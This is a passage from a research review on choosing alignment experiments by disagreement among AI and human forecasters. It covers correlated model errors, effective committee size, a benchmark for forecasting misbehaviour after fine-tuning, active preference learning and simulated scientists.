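Varying the prompts can be more useful if each one contains different evidence. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), AI forecasters that are each given a different part of the evidence are less prone to herding than forecasters given the same material, and they revise their forecasts more substantially after exchanging views.

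Using several developers' models seems to work better than sampling one model repeatedly. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The goal was an uncertainty score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Adding disagreement between models improved the score on average on all ten main tasks. In a separate test on short factual questions, the chance that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

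The improvement was largest on tasks with a single correct answer. On tasks such as summarising a text, models can disagree because there are many good answers, and their disagreement is then weak evidence of which one is wrong. A forecasting question has the same problem if predictors can read it in several ways, which is another reason to decide in advance what counts as a "yes".

Hamidieh and colleagues calculate the disagreement between models by subtracting the variation among one model's own answers from the total variation. A team can do something similar with probabilities by asking each model several times, averaging its answers, and scoring only the differences between the averages. If one model answers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and another answers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, both average 0.5, so the experiment's disagreement score is zero even though the six answers vary.

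Networks trained on the same data from different random starts end up with different weights. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data don't, which is roughly what a disagreement score should measure. Ensembles of reward models, which some researchers use to choose queries for human raters, are often built this way. But training a large language model several times is too expensive for most teams. Adding random noise to one model is cheaper, though Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the resulting copies can be too alike to reveal a mistake they share. For the simplest forecasters, a new random start changes nothing. A logistic regression, for instance, normally has a single best fit, and training finds it from any starting point.

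Many builders of statistical forecasters choose similar variables and equations, even though these choices ought to be a better source of disagreement. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of the US epidemic. The models fell into a few families, and within a family the correlation between two models' errors was often above 0.95. Combining the hub's forecasts brought a 34% improvement, compared with the 97% that 28 unbiased models with independent errors would have brought.

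Human experts can explain the theory behind a forecast, so it is easier to say which theory a surprising result would count against. But they misread questions, as Baig, Joren and Benton found when experts compared research proposals. To prevent this, the experts could discuss what the question means before anyone writes down a forecast, as long as they keep their forecasts to themselves.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of members

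Two predictors have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong on the same experiments in the same direction. Suppose a committee has n members whose errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is r. The variance of the committee's average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and this would be σ²/n. We can therefore ask how many independent members would have the same variance as the actual committee:

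effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten members with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent members. Adding more members of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

| Correlation | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
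| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Correlation between members' errors also makes the disagreement score miss more of those errors. By the ambiguity decomposition, disagreement reflects only part of the members' average squared error. For ten members, that part is 90% if their errors are independent and 36% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from the public leaderboard HELM, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked one of the three wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, it happened 42% of the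 time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, and so did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing the best models for a committee therefore tends to mean choosing models that make similar mistakes. Part of the effect might come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so models can easily agree more often than they would by picking wrong answers at random. Neither point helps a committee much, though, because predictors that choose the same plausible wrong answer still share an error.

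In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and the first five alone counted as 2.0. The panel's majority vote beat its best single member on only one of the three datasets, by 0.2 percentage points.

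Differences in sentence difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed about each sentence, explain little of the correlation. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentences of similar difficulty, which would preserve any correlation due to difficulty, and the mean correlation dropped to 0.06.

For human annotators, the effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. This makes human errors look more independent than they are.

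The correlations seem to be even higher for actual forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes three forecasters equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may be responsible. Spiro also cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

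The figure of 0.77 partly reflects luck, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the result, and chance in the result affects every forecaster's error. If every event were a fair coin toss, and two forecasters estimated the probability with independent mistakes of typically 0.2, the correlation between their errors as Spiro measures them would be 0.86. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users of the forecasting website that supplied the questions had about half the models' mean squared error, so much of the models' error was avoidable, although the users may also have seen news that the models hadn't. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a correlation coefficient doesn't measure a constant bias like that.

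A team can reduce the effect of luck in alignment experiments by running some of them with several random seeds and comparing the forecasts with the share of runs that give a "yes" result.

### Choosing members that complement each other

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, looked for the best committee of five forecasts, choosing from five AI models. They scored every combination with at most three forecasts from any one model on 113 yes/no tournament questions about world events. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had fine-tuned for forecasting, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5.

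Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but the hardest to replace. Without it, the best available committee scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best committee on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so a different committee might be best on other questions. The ambiguity decomposition also implies that a committee gains more from a somewhat weaker but different member than from another copy of its best one.

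A different member can also be too weak to help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept a fraction p₁ and p₂ of all false claims and their errors have a correlation r, then both accept a fraction

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a model accepts 30% of false claims, and we pair it with an equally accurate model from the same family. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 16.6% of the false claims. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 14.5%. But if the replacement accepts 40% of false claims and the correlation is still 0.26, the shared errors rise to 17.8%, more than with the original pair.

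Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example on 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's verdicts with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but they accepted nearly as many of the same false claims (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another type of probe, the different-family pairs accepted slightly more (8.9% compared with 8.4%). So a team that chooses members by developer should also compare the members' records. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs can't show how often all members fail at once, so even that comparison is incomplete.

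### Training members to disagree

One can train predictors to differ instead of looking for ones that happen to. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues proposed DivDis, a method for doing this when several rules fit the training data equally well. For example, every cow in the training photos might stand on grass and every camel on sand. A network could then classify the photos perfectly by learning to recognise either the animal or the ground.

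DivDis has two stages:

1. Diversify. It trains several classifiers that must all give the right answers on the labelled data, but it rewards them for giving different answers on new, unlabelled data. In the example, one classifier may learn to recognise the animal and another the ground.
2. Disambiguate. People label a few of the new examples, such as a cow on sand, and the method keeps the classifier that gets them right.

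An alignment team could do something similar with forecasters of fine-tuning results. One forecaster might predict deception from a dataset's false statements and another from its confident tone. If every harmful dataset so far has had both features, past results can't show which forecaster is better. The team could test this by fine-tuning a model on false statements written in a hesitant tone.

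Manufactured disagreement, where predictors disagree only because somebody asked them to, can mislead the team. In Experiment 3, all four predictors give "yes" a probability of 0.05. Suppose the team instructs C and D to argue for the opposite view, and both raise their forecasts to 0.45. The expected information gain rises from zero to 0.17 bits, about six times that of Experiment 4, although nobody has learned anything about either experiment.

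DivDis guards against this by requiring every classifier to fit the labelled data. A team can likewise check whether its contrarian predictors would have forecast past experiments as well as the others did. If they wouldn't have, their disagreement isn't a reason to run an experiment. This check works only if there are enough past results, because almost any theory can fit a handful. And if the past results point to one theory, a method that requires predictors to differ will produce disagreements based on noise.

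### How skilled the members have to be

A committee is also no use if its members differ but forecast poorly. The best evidence on how well AI systems forecast alignment experiments comes from AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues released in September 2026. It has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will make one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour measurably more common.

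Chen and colleagues score forecasters mainly by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen experiment that came out "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that came out "no", with ties counting as half. For example, a forecaster might give 0.6 and 0.3 to two experiments that came out "yes", and 0.4 and 0.1 to two that came out "no". Of the four possible pairs, only 0.3 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every forecast wouldn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

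The test covered 426 results from fine-tuning the five strongest models on datasets excluded from the forecasters' training data. Seventeen leading language models, given only a task description and a sample of the dataset, forecast these results with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models did no better at forecasting the effect of fine-tuning on themselves, with an AUROC of 0.45.

A forecaster that Chen and colleagues built reached 0.801. It splits the problem into four numbers:

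- how often this kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier experiments
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards it
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards whichever misbehaviour it promotes most
- how often the model already misbehaved in this way before fine-tuning.

An AI agent searches the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, which a second model turns into the two numbers about the dataset. A logistic regression then combines the four numbers into a probability, with weights learned from 2,336 results for 12 weaker models.

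Most of the differences between the prompted models could be noise. With only 95 "yes" results out of 426, a forecaster guessing at random would score between 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of tests. The true range is probably wider, because the results come from only 27 fine-tuned models, and results from the same model tend to be correlated. The best prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6, seems to have some skill, but a difference such as 0.52 versus 0.58 is weak evidence that one model forecasts better than another.

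The same is true of their disagreements about a single experiment. Suppose predictors only ever forecast 0.9 or 0.1, half of all experiments come out "yes", and the predictors are right equally often in both directions. Their AUROC is then simply the share of forecasts that point the right way, so we can correct their stated probabilities and recalculate what Experiment 1 would teach:

| AUROC of the members | Corrected forecasts | Expected gain (bits) |
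|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.066 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.278 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.531 |

If the predictors have an AUROC of 0.55, the experiment would provide about one seventieth of the information that their stated forecasts imply, and ranking a pool of experiments by their disagreement would be close to choosing at random. With an AUROC of 0.80, the experiment would provide more than half of the implied information.

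Human experts may have the same problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, groups of five researchers predicted which of two ideas in their own field would work better. The majority vote was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but they would have agreed with it 69% of the time if everyone had guessed at random. Chance could therefore explain most of the agreement and disagreement among these experts.

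Models seem to forecast ordinary machine-learning experiments better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found that five recent models correctly predicted 69% to 82% of the time whether a change to a program would raise or lower its score, though all five underestimated how much the score would change. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance in the outcomes.

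A forecaster can also score well on a whole benchmark but lack the particular skill a team needs. Using the frequency of each kind of misbehaviour in earlier experiments as the forecast gave an AUROC of 0.713, better than every prompted model. But this forecast is the same for every dataset, so its AUROC is 0.5 for a team that wants to know which datasets will cause deception. The full forecaster of Chen and colleagues still reaches 0.79 when comparisons are limited to one kind of misbehaviour. It is much weaker at predicting how two models will differ after training on the same dataset, because only one of its four numbers depends on the model.

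Calibration also matters, because disagreement scores use the predicted probabilities without correcting them. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol combine the four numbers by itself, it ranked the experiments almost as well as the regression did (0.785), but its mean squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always answering 22%, the share of "yes" results in the test, would have given 0.173. A team should therefore correct its predictors' probabilities against past results before scoring disagreement.

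AlignmentForecastBench offers some candidates for a better committee. Three leading models had AUROCs of 0.57–0.64, which rose to 0.72–0.76 when their prompts included results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. An open model that Chen and colleagues trained on past results reached 0.68. Together with the four-number forecaster, these could form a committee whose members rely on different information. Chen and colleagues tested the predictors one at a time, so we don't yet know how much they disagree or whether their disagreements point to informative experiments.

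Giving every committee member the same table of earlier results would probably make their forecasts more alike. Each member could instead receive the results of a different weaker model and still get most of the improvement in forecasting. Most of that improvement came from the first weaker model in the table, and going from about seven weaker models to eleven did not improve forecasts further. However, the weaker models' results are likely to be correlated, which limits how independent the members could become.

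A team can't easily check its members' skill on its own experiments. With 20 past results, five of them "yes", a predictor who guesses will have an AUROC between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of cases. The team would struggle to distinguish even the best forecaster in the benchmark from one who guesses. It can use the larger benchmark to check AI members instead, if its own experiments are similar enough. Human experts can't easily make hundreds of forecasts, so their skill will usually remain uncertain.

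## How many experiments the method has saved

The clearest measurement of how much well-chosen experiments can save comes from a laboratory robot that studied yeast. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes how the robot proposed hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted. Its experiments cost about a third as much as those chosen by a rule that always picks the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as those chosen at random.

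### A robot that studied yeast

Yeast makes certain amino acids through a chain of reactions, each of which needs an enzyme. A strain that lacks the gene for one of these enzymes can't grow without an added nutrient that bypasses the missing step. If indole restores growth but anthranilate doesn't, for example, the missing enzyme must act between the two in the chain. Each hypothesis matched a gene to an enzyme, so it predicted growth or no growth for every combination of nutrients.

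According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had strains each lacking one of eight genes, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs. This made 45 nutrient combinations per gene, or 360 possible experiments. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days, but the robot had five rounds, or ten days.

King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give the selection rule. The robot estimated what it would spend in total if it ran a given experiment next, and picked the experiment with the lowest estimate:

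expected total = price of this experiment + average price of the others × expected uncertainty left

The rule measures uncertainty as the entropy of the remaining hypotheses in bits, except that it rounds each hypothesis's surprise up to a whole number. A "growth" or "no growth" result provides at most one bit, so the number of bits left is roughly how many experiments remain.

Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and the other experiments cost £100 on average. One candidate costs £40 and splits the hypotheses evenly. Another costs £5, but seven of the eight hypotheses make the same prediction for it.

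| | Even split | Lopsided split |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £40 | £5 |
| Expected uncertainty left, as the rule counts it (bits) | 2 | 2.6 |
| Expected total | £240 | £267.50 |
| Information per pound (bits) | 0.025 | 0.109 |

The robot would choose the even split, although the other experiment provides over four times as much information per pound. Its rule includes the cost of removing the remaining uncertainty with experiments at the average price, which is left out when each experiment's score is simply divided by its cost. An alignment team with a few very cheap experiments and many expensive ones could use the same formula.

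Much of the hundredfold saving probably has little to do with disagreement between hypotheses. The nutrients' relative prices ran from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate. If a pair of nutrients costs the sum of their prices, a randomly chosen experiment costs about 2,100 on average, and phosphoenolpyruvate accounts for nearly nine tenths of that. An experimenter who never bought it would have cut the average almost eightfold without considering any hypotheses.

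The threefold saving over the cheapest-first rule better shows what the hypotheses contributed, because that rule also avoided expensive chemicals. King and colleagues also report that the robot's rule was significantly faster than the other two. They measured speed in rounds of experiments, so prices don't affect that comparison.

People did as well as the robot. Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison quote the 2004 paper's comparison with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, which found no significant difference between the robot and the best human in the number of rounds needed. The rule therefore saved a great deal compared with careless selection and apparently nothing compared with the most skilled person. (It did save that person's time.)

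The conditions were also favourable. Biologists already knew what the eight genes did, so the correct answers were among the hypotheses. King and colleagues had also adjusted their model of the pathway to fit their own growth experiments as well as existing knowledge. An alignment team can't be sure that its list of theories includes the true one. But the robot's measurements had about 25% noise, mostly because it didn't work in a sterile environment, so a similar error rate in a deception test wouldn't by itself prevent the method from saving experiments.

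Even a perfect selection rule could not have identified every gene's enzyme, because it could only choose among the available experiments. For five of the eight genes, more than one enzyme still fitted the results at the end, because the robot lacked the nutrients that would have distinguished them. For instance, three of the enzymes act between anthranilate and indole, and the robot had none of the compounds from the steps in between.

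The robot's threefold saving is similar to the 2.5-fold gain that Igoe and colleagues measured against a harder baseline, the choices of a leading language model.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Alignment researchers have for years tested disagreement as a way to choose training data rather than alignment experiments. The data are people's answers about which of two outputs they prefer. These answers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, and an AI system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Each answer takes a person only seconds or minutes, and a team collects thousands of them.

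In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. They trained three reward models to predict the answers, each on a different random resample of the answers so far. Whenever they needed more comparisons, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they could use, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance.

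Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs to measure the effect of choosing by variance. They used 700 answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game, and averaged the results over five and three runs respectively. The answers came from the task's true score, so human errors could not have affected the committee's predictions. Even so, choosing by variance made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving later summarised the results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose by the expected value of information.

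The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Comparisons collected throughout training covered the situations that the player reached as it improved. An alignment team faces a similar problem when new models replace the ones its pool was written for.

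There was also little money to save. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. A rule that halved the number of comparisons would have saved $18.

Reducing the number of human comparisons became more important with language models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, note that 100,000 comparisons of text summaries, at five minutes each, amount to more than four years of full-time work. They trained a committee of models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people had preferred. To build it, they copied one pre-trained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on a different resample of the data.

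Each selection method received 4,096 answers. At every step, it chose one of 16 random comparisons to be answered. One method chose the comparison with the highest variance among the committee's forecasts. Another chose the one where the forecast was closest to 50%, and a third chose the one whose summaries a randomly picked committee member rated highest. Over five training runs each, none did significantly better than random choice.

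Such a failure could have several causes. The committee's disagreement might be a poor predictor of its error, the formula that uses disagreement to choose comparisons might be bad, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no method of choosing among them could help much. To check the first possibility, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and used its answers in place of people's. This gave them the true probability of every answer, so they could measure the committee's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the committee's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36 across the settings they tried.

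A correlation of 0.36 doesn't help much in picking one item out of 16. If scores and errors were normally distributed, the item with the highest score would have an error about 0.7 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.8 if the correlation were perfect.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. They conjecture that this is hard to avoid. Fine-tuning works with little data because the result stays close to the original model, but members that stay close to the same original can't disagree much about what it got wrong. They suggest training several smaller models from scratch. Their test may also have understated the gain, since the methods could choose only among existing pairs of summaries.

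More recent studies of preference data have found mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection in online direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons of its own outputs without a separate reward model. The paper attributes this to how much modern models have already learned in pre-training and to the many useful comparisons their own outputs provide, which make a random sample good enough. Its experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and only one selection strategy, which used entropy and no committee.

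*LEMUR* (2026) found a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. The amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered considerably more than which segments the method chose. Christiano and colleagues also noticed this in 2017, when their reward models learned much more per comparison from longer clips. This suggests that a team running alignment experiments might gain more by measuring 16 behaviours in each fine-tuned model than by refining its choice of which model to fine-tune.

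*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. It matched or beat static methods of building a preference dataset with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. But the two new methods it proposes select pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. Committee members will often agree about which response in such a pair is better, so this is close to the opposite of selecting pairs where predictors disagree. It suits the paper's purpose, because clear contrasts help train a good language model. The sixfold saving in training data is therefore weak evidence about how to choose experiments that teach researchers something.

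Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also argue for matching the rule to the purpose. Many existing methods borrow criteria from classical experimental design, which Zhao and Jun consider badly suited to learning preferences. Their two algorithms needed fewer answers than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

These results suggest that selecting by disagreement alone is unlikely to save many labels for preference data. Random choice competes well when there are many questions and each answer contributes a little. Alignment experiments are fewer and more varied, so careful selection could help more, but the committee's members will often be language models with much in common, as Gleave and Irving's were.

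### One strong model as the chooser

In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal test, Claude Opus 5.5 decided by itself what to try next and was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. Because a single model made the choices, the result is not evidence for choosing experiments by disagreement, but it does provide a baseline that a committee of predictors would have to beat.

The human baseline was demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, had at least two of them attempt each task, and kept only the best attempt. They gave each model six attempts per task and averaged them. They compared two attempts by measuring how much computing time the stronger one needed to reach the weaker one's final score. If an expert finishes 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20 hours, the model's ratio is 2.

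The average of 2.3 is very uncertain, mainly because it comes from only eight tasks, whose ratios often differed by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's ratio. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a ratio of 0.03. Since December 2025, the ratio of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

Opus 5.5 was also far less expensive, at an average of $282 per attempt, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A committee of several leading models could cost several times as much as one model and still cost much less than an expert, so price alone isn't enough to choose between a committee and a single model.

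The TasteVal tasks also suit a single optimiser because each has a score to maximise and a quick, reliable way to measure it, so the best next experiment is often one that everybody expects to work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. Research on how models misbehave resembles the hidden-score tasks, because researchers have to work out for themselves what would count as progress.

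In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the humans with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This weakness matters for any selection rule, because a model that mistakes noise for a finding will base its next experiments on that noise, however well it chooses them.

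Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. This version commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain might be chance. Forecasting may have contributed to any real gain, but this version also read more of the literature, and nobody has separated the effects.

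Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting directly as well, on 1,173 experiments from 120 earlier attempts. Each model saw the description of an experiment and the results of the ones before it, and predicted the score. They measured the error relative to how much scores typically changed from one experiment to the next:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same score as last time | 0.608 |
| Best score so far | 0.561 |
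| Estimated limit set by chance | 0.211 or more |

Models have closed about half the gap between the first row and the last, reaching an error of about 0.41. Jaffe and Sherburn expect good forecasts to save computing time as a committee would, by showing researchers which experiments they can skip. A committee's advantage should be largest when forecasts are good but still well short of the limit, because perfect forecasters would all agree and learn nothing from an experiment.

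Skill at these tasks may not carry over to judging alignment research. In TASTE, a test by Baig and colleagues, models chose between pairs of AI safety proposals, and the correct answer was the one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Claude Opus 5 performed near chance, even though its experiments in TasteVal were about as efficient as those of the best experts. The intervals are about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. A larger problem is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal led to anything, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

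### Testing the method on past alignment experiments

No published study appears to have ranked alignment experiments by disagreement among predictors and tested whether researchers learned more from the top-ranked ones than from the same number chosen at random. Leaving aside the effect of expensive chemicals, the savings measured elsewhere range from none to about threefold. These results don't show where in that range alignment experiments would fall.

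The results behind AlignmentForecastBench would allow a first test without any new training. Chen and colleagues have already fine-tuned the models and recorded what happened, so a program could hide the results and reveal them one run at a time, as if a team were choosing which run to pay for next:

1. Hide the results of the 154 fine-tuning runs on the 12 weaker models, except for a few runs drawn at random as a start.
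2. Have each committee member forecast the results of every hidden run, using only what is already visible.
3. Choose a run by the rule under test, and reveal its results.
4. Retrain one fixed forecaster on everything visible, and measure its error on the 426 results from the five strongest models.
5. Repeat until no hidden runs remain, then start again with a different random start.

The forecaster in step 4 should be the same for every selection rule. Otherwise a committee might look good because its members forecast well rather than because it chose informative runs. The saving is the difference in the number of runs that two rules need to reach the same error. If random choice needed 30 runs and disagreement needed 20, the method would have saved 10 runs, or a third.

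Since each run provides results for up to 16 behaviours, the committee should rank runs by the joint gain from all of them.

The method could save only a limited number of runs. Chen and colleagues trained their own forecaster on random subsets of the results and found that it improved steeply at first and levelled off by about 1,000 results. At 16 results per run, that is at least 63 runs. The number is probably higher, because their subsets drew single results from many runs, whereas a team gets related results in groups of 16. Once a forecaster trained on randomly chosen runs has levelled off, no other selection rule can do much better, so the comparison should concentrate on the first few dozen runs.

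Random choice is also too weak to be the only baseline. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explains more of the variation in results than the choice of model or behaviour does, so a disagreement rule might beat random choice merely because it tries more datasets. Choosing runs at random but evenly across datasets would show whether this is the explanation. The test should also include a baseline in which a single strong model chooses the next run, as in TasteVal.

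The pool also contains near-copies. Half of the benchmark's 32 datasets are variations on two ordinary training corpora, with 0% to 50% harmful examples mixed in. If the committee disagrees about one of these mixtures, it will probably disagree about similar ones too. This overlap makes the pool a realistic test of rules that choose several runs at once.

Forecasting also takes compute. The 154 runs involve up to 2,464 questions, so five models answering each question five times would make up to 61,600 forecasts. Repeating this after every result would be wasteful. The committee could instead update its forecasts after every ten runs, or update only those for the highest-ranked runs. Either way, the comparison should include the compute the disagreement rule uses for forecasting.

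Starting a replay again takes no training, so repeated replays can average out the luck of the starting runs. The luck in the benchmark itself would remain, because every replay would be tested on the same 27 fine-tuned models, and a saving of 10% would be hard to tell from zero. Chen and colleagues have also published their data, so the results may be in the training data of a forecaster trained after September 2026, which could then recall them instead of predicting them.

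A small new experiment would avoid the memorisation problem. Chen and colleagues didn't run 86 of the 240 combinations of model and dataset in the training part of their benchmark. A team could collect forecasts for those 86, then run the fine-tuning for the 20 with the highest joint gain and for 20 chosen at random from all 86. They could train separate copies of the same forecaster on the results from each set. Comparing the two forecasters on the test results would show which set was more useful for training, at least for short fine-tuning runs whose outcome is a score on a multiple-choice test.

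## Why choosing by disagreement can do worse than choosing at random

In two simulations of scientific research, researchers who chose experiments where theories disagreed ended up with worse theories than researchers who chose experiments at random. Neither simulation was about alignment, but the most likely explanation for the results would apply to any team whose theories are all somewhat wrong.

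### Simulated scientists

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists studying an artificial world. The paper is the preprint of a study published in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*.

Each observation of this world is a list of 20 or 100 numbers, such as the height, weight and memory score of an alien animal. The observations form 2, 10 or 30 clusters. To run an experiment, a scientist sets one of the numbers and the world determines the others. A scientist's theory is a small neural network that compresses an observation into three or six numbers and then reconstructs the observation from them. The theory's error measures how far the reconstruction is from the observation.

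The study compares seven strategies. A scientist who follows disagreement picks a past observation on which their own theory and a colleague's make very different predictions, then makes a new observation close to it. Confirmation does the same with past observations that the scientist's own theory explains well, and falsification with those it explains badly. Two more strategies combine disagreement with either confirmation or falsification. Novelty looks for observations as different as possible from earlier ones, and the seventh strategy samples at random. Scientists using any of the other six start with ten random observations and pick 10% of later experiments at random.

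In the first experiment, Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations with different worlds, group sizes and ways of sharing results. They measured each group's error on the data it had collected and on a representative sample of the world. The table shows the average difference from random choice, so a negative number means a smaller error:

| Strategy | Error on own data | Error on the world |
|---|---|---|
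| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Scientists who followed disagreement explained their own data better than scientists who sampled at random, but they explained the world less well. The 95% intervals for these differences, −445 to −364 and +554 to +780 respectively, both exclude zero. Real scientists see only how well they explain their own data, so they would have concluded that their strategy was working. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress".

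Random choice did at least as well as every other strategy after both 50 and 300 observations. The ranking stayed the same in 8,906 further simulations in which each theory first learned from 10, 50 or 100 random observations. This is discouraging for a team that plans to begin with random experiments and switch to choosing by disagreement once its theories have improved.

Dubova and colleagues also found that groups whose theories differed more had larger errors. We would expect this from the ambiguity decomposition, because theories that make different predictions can't all be accurate.

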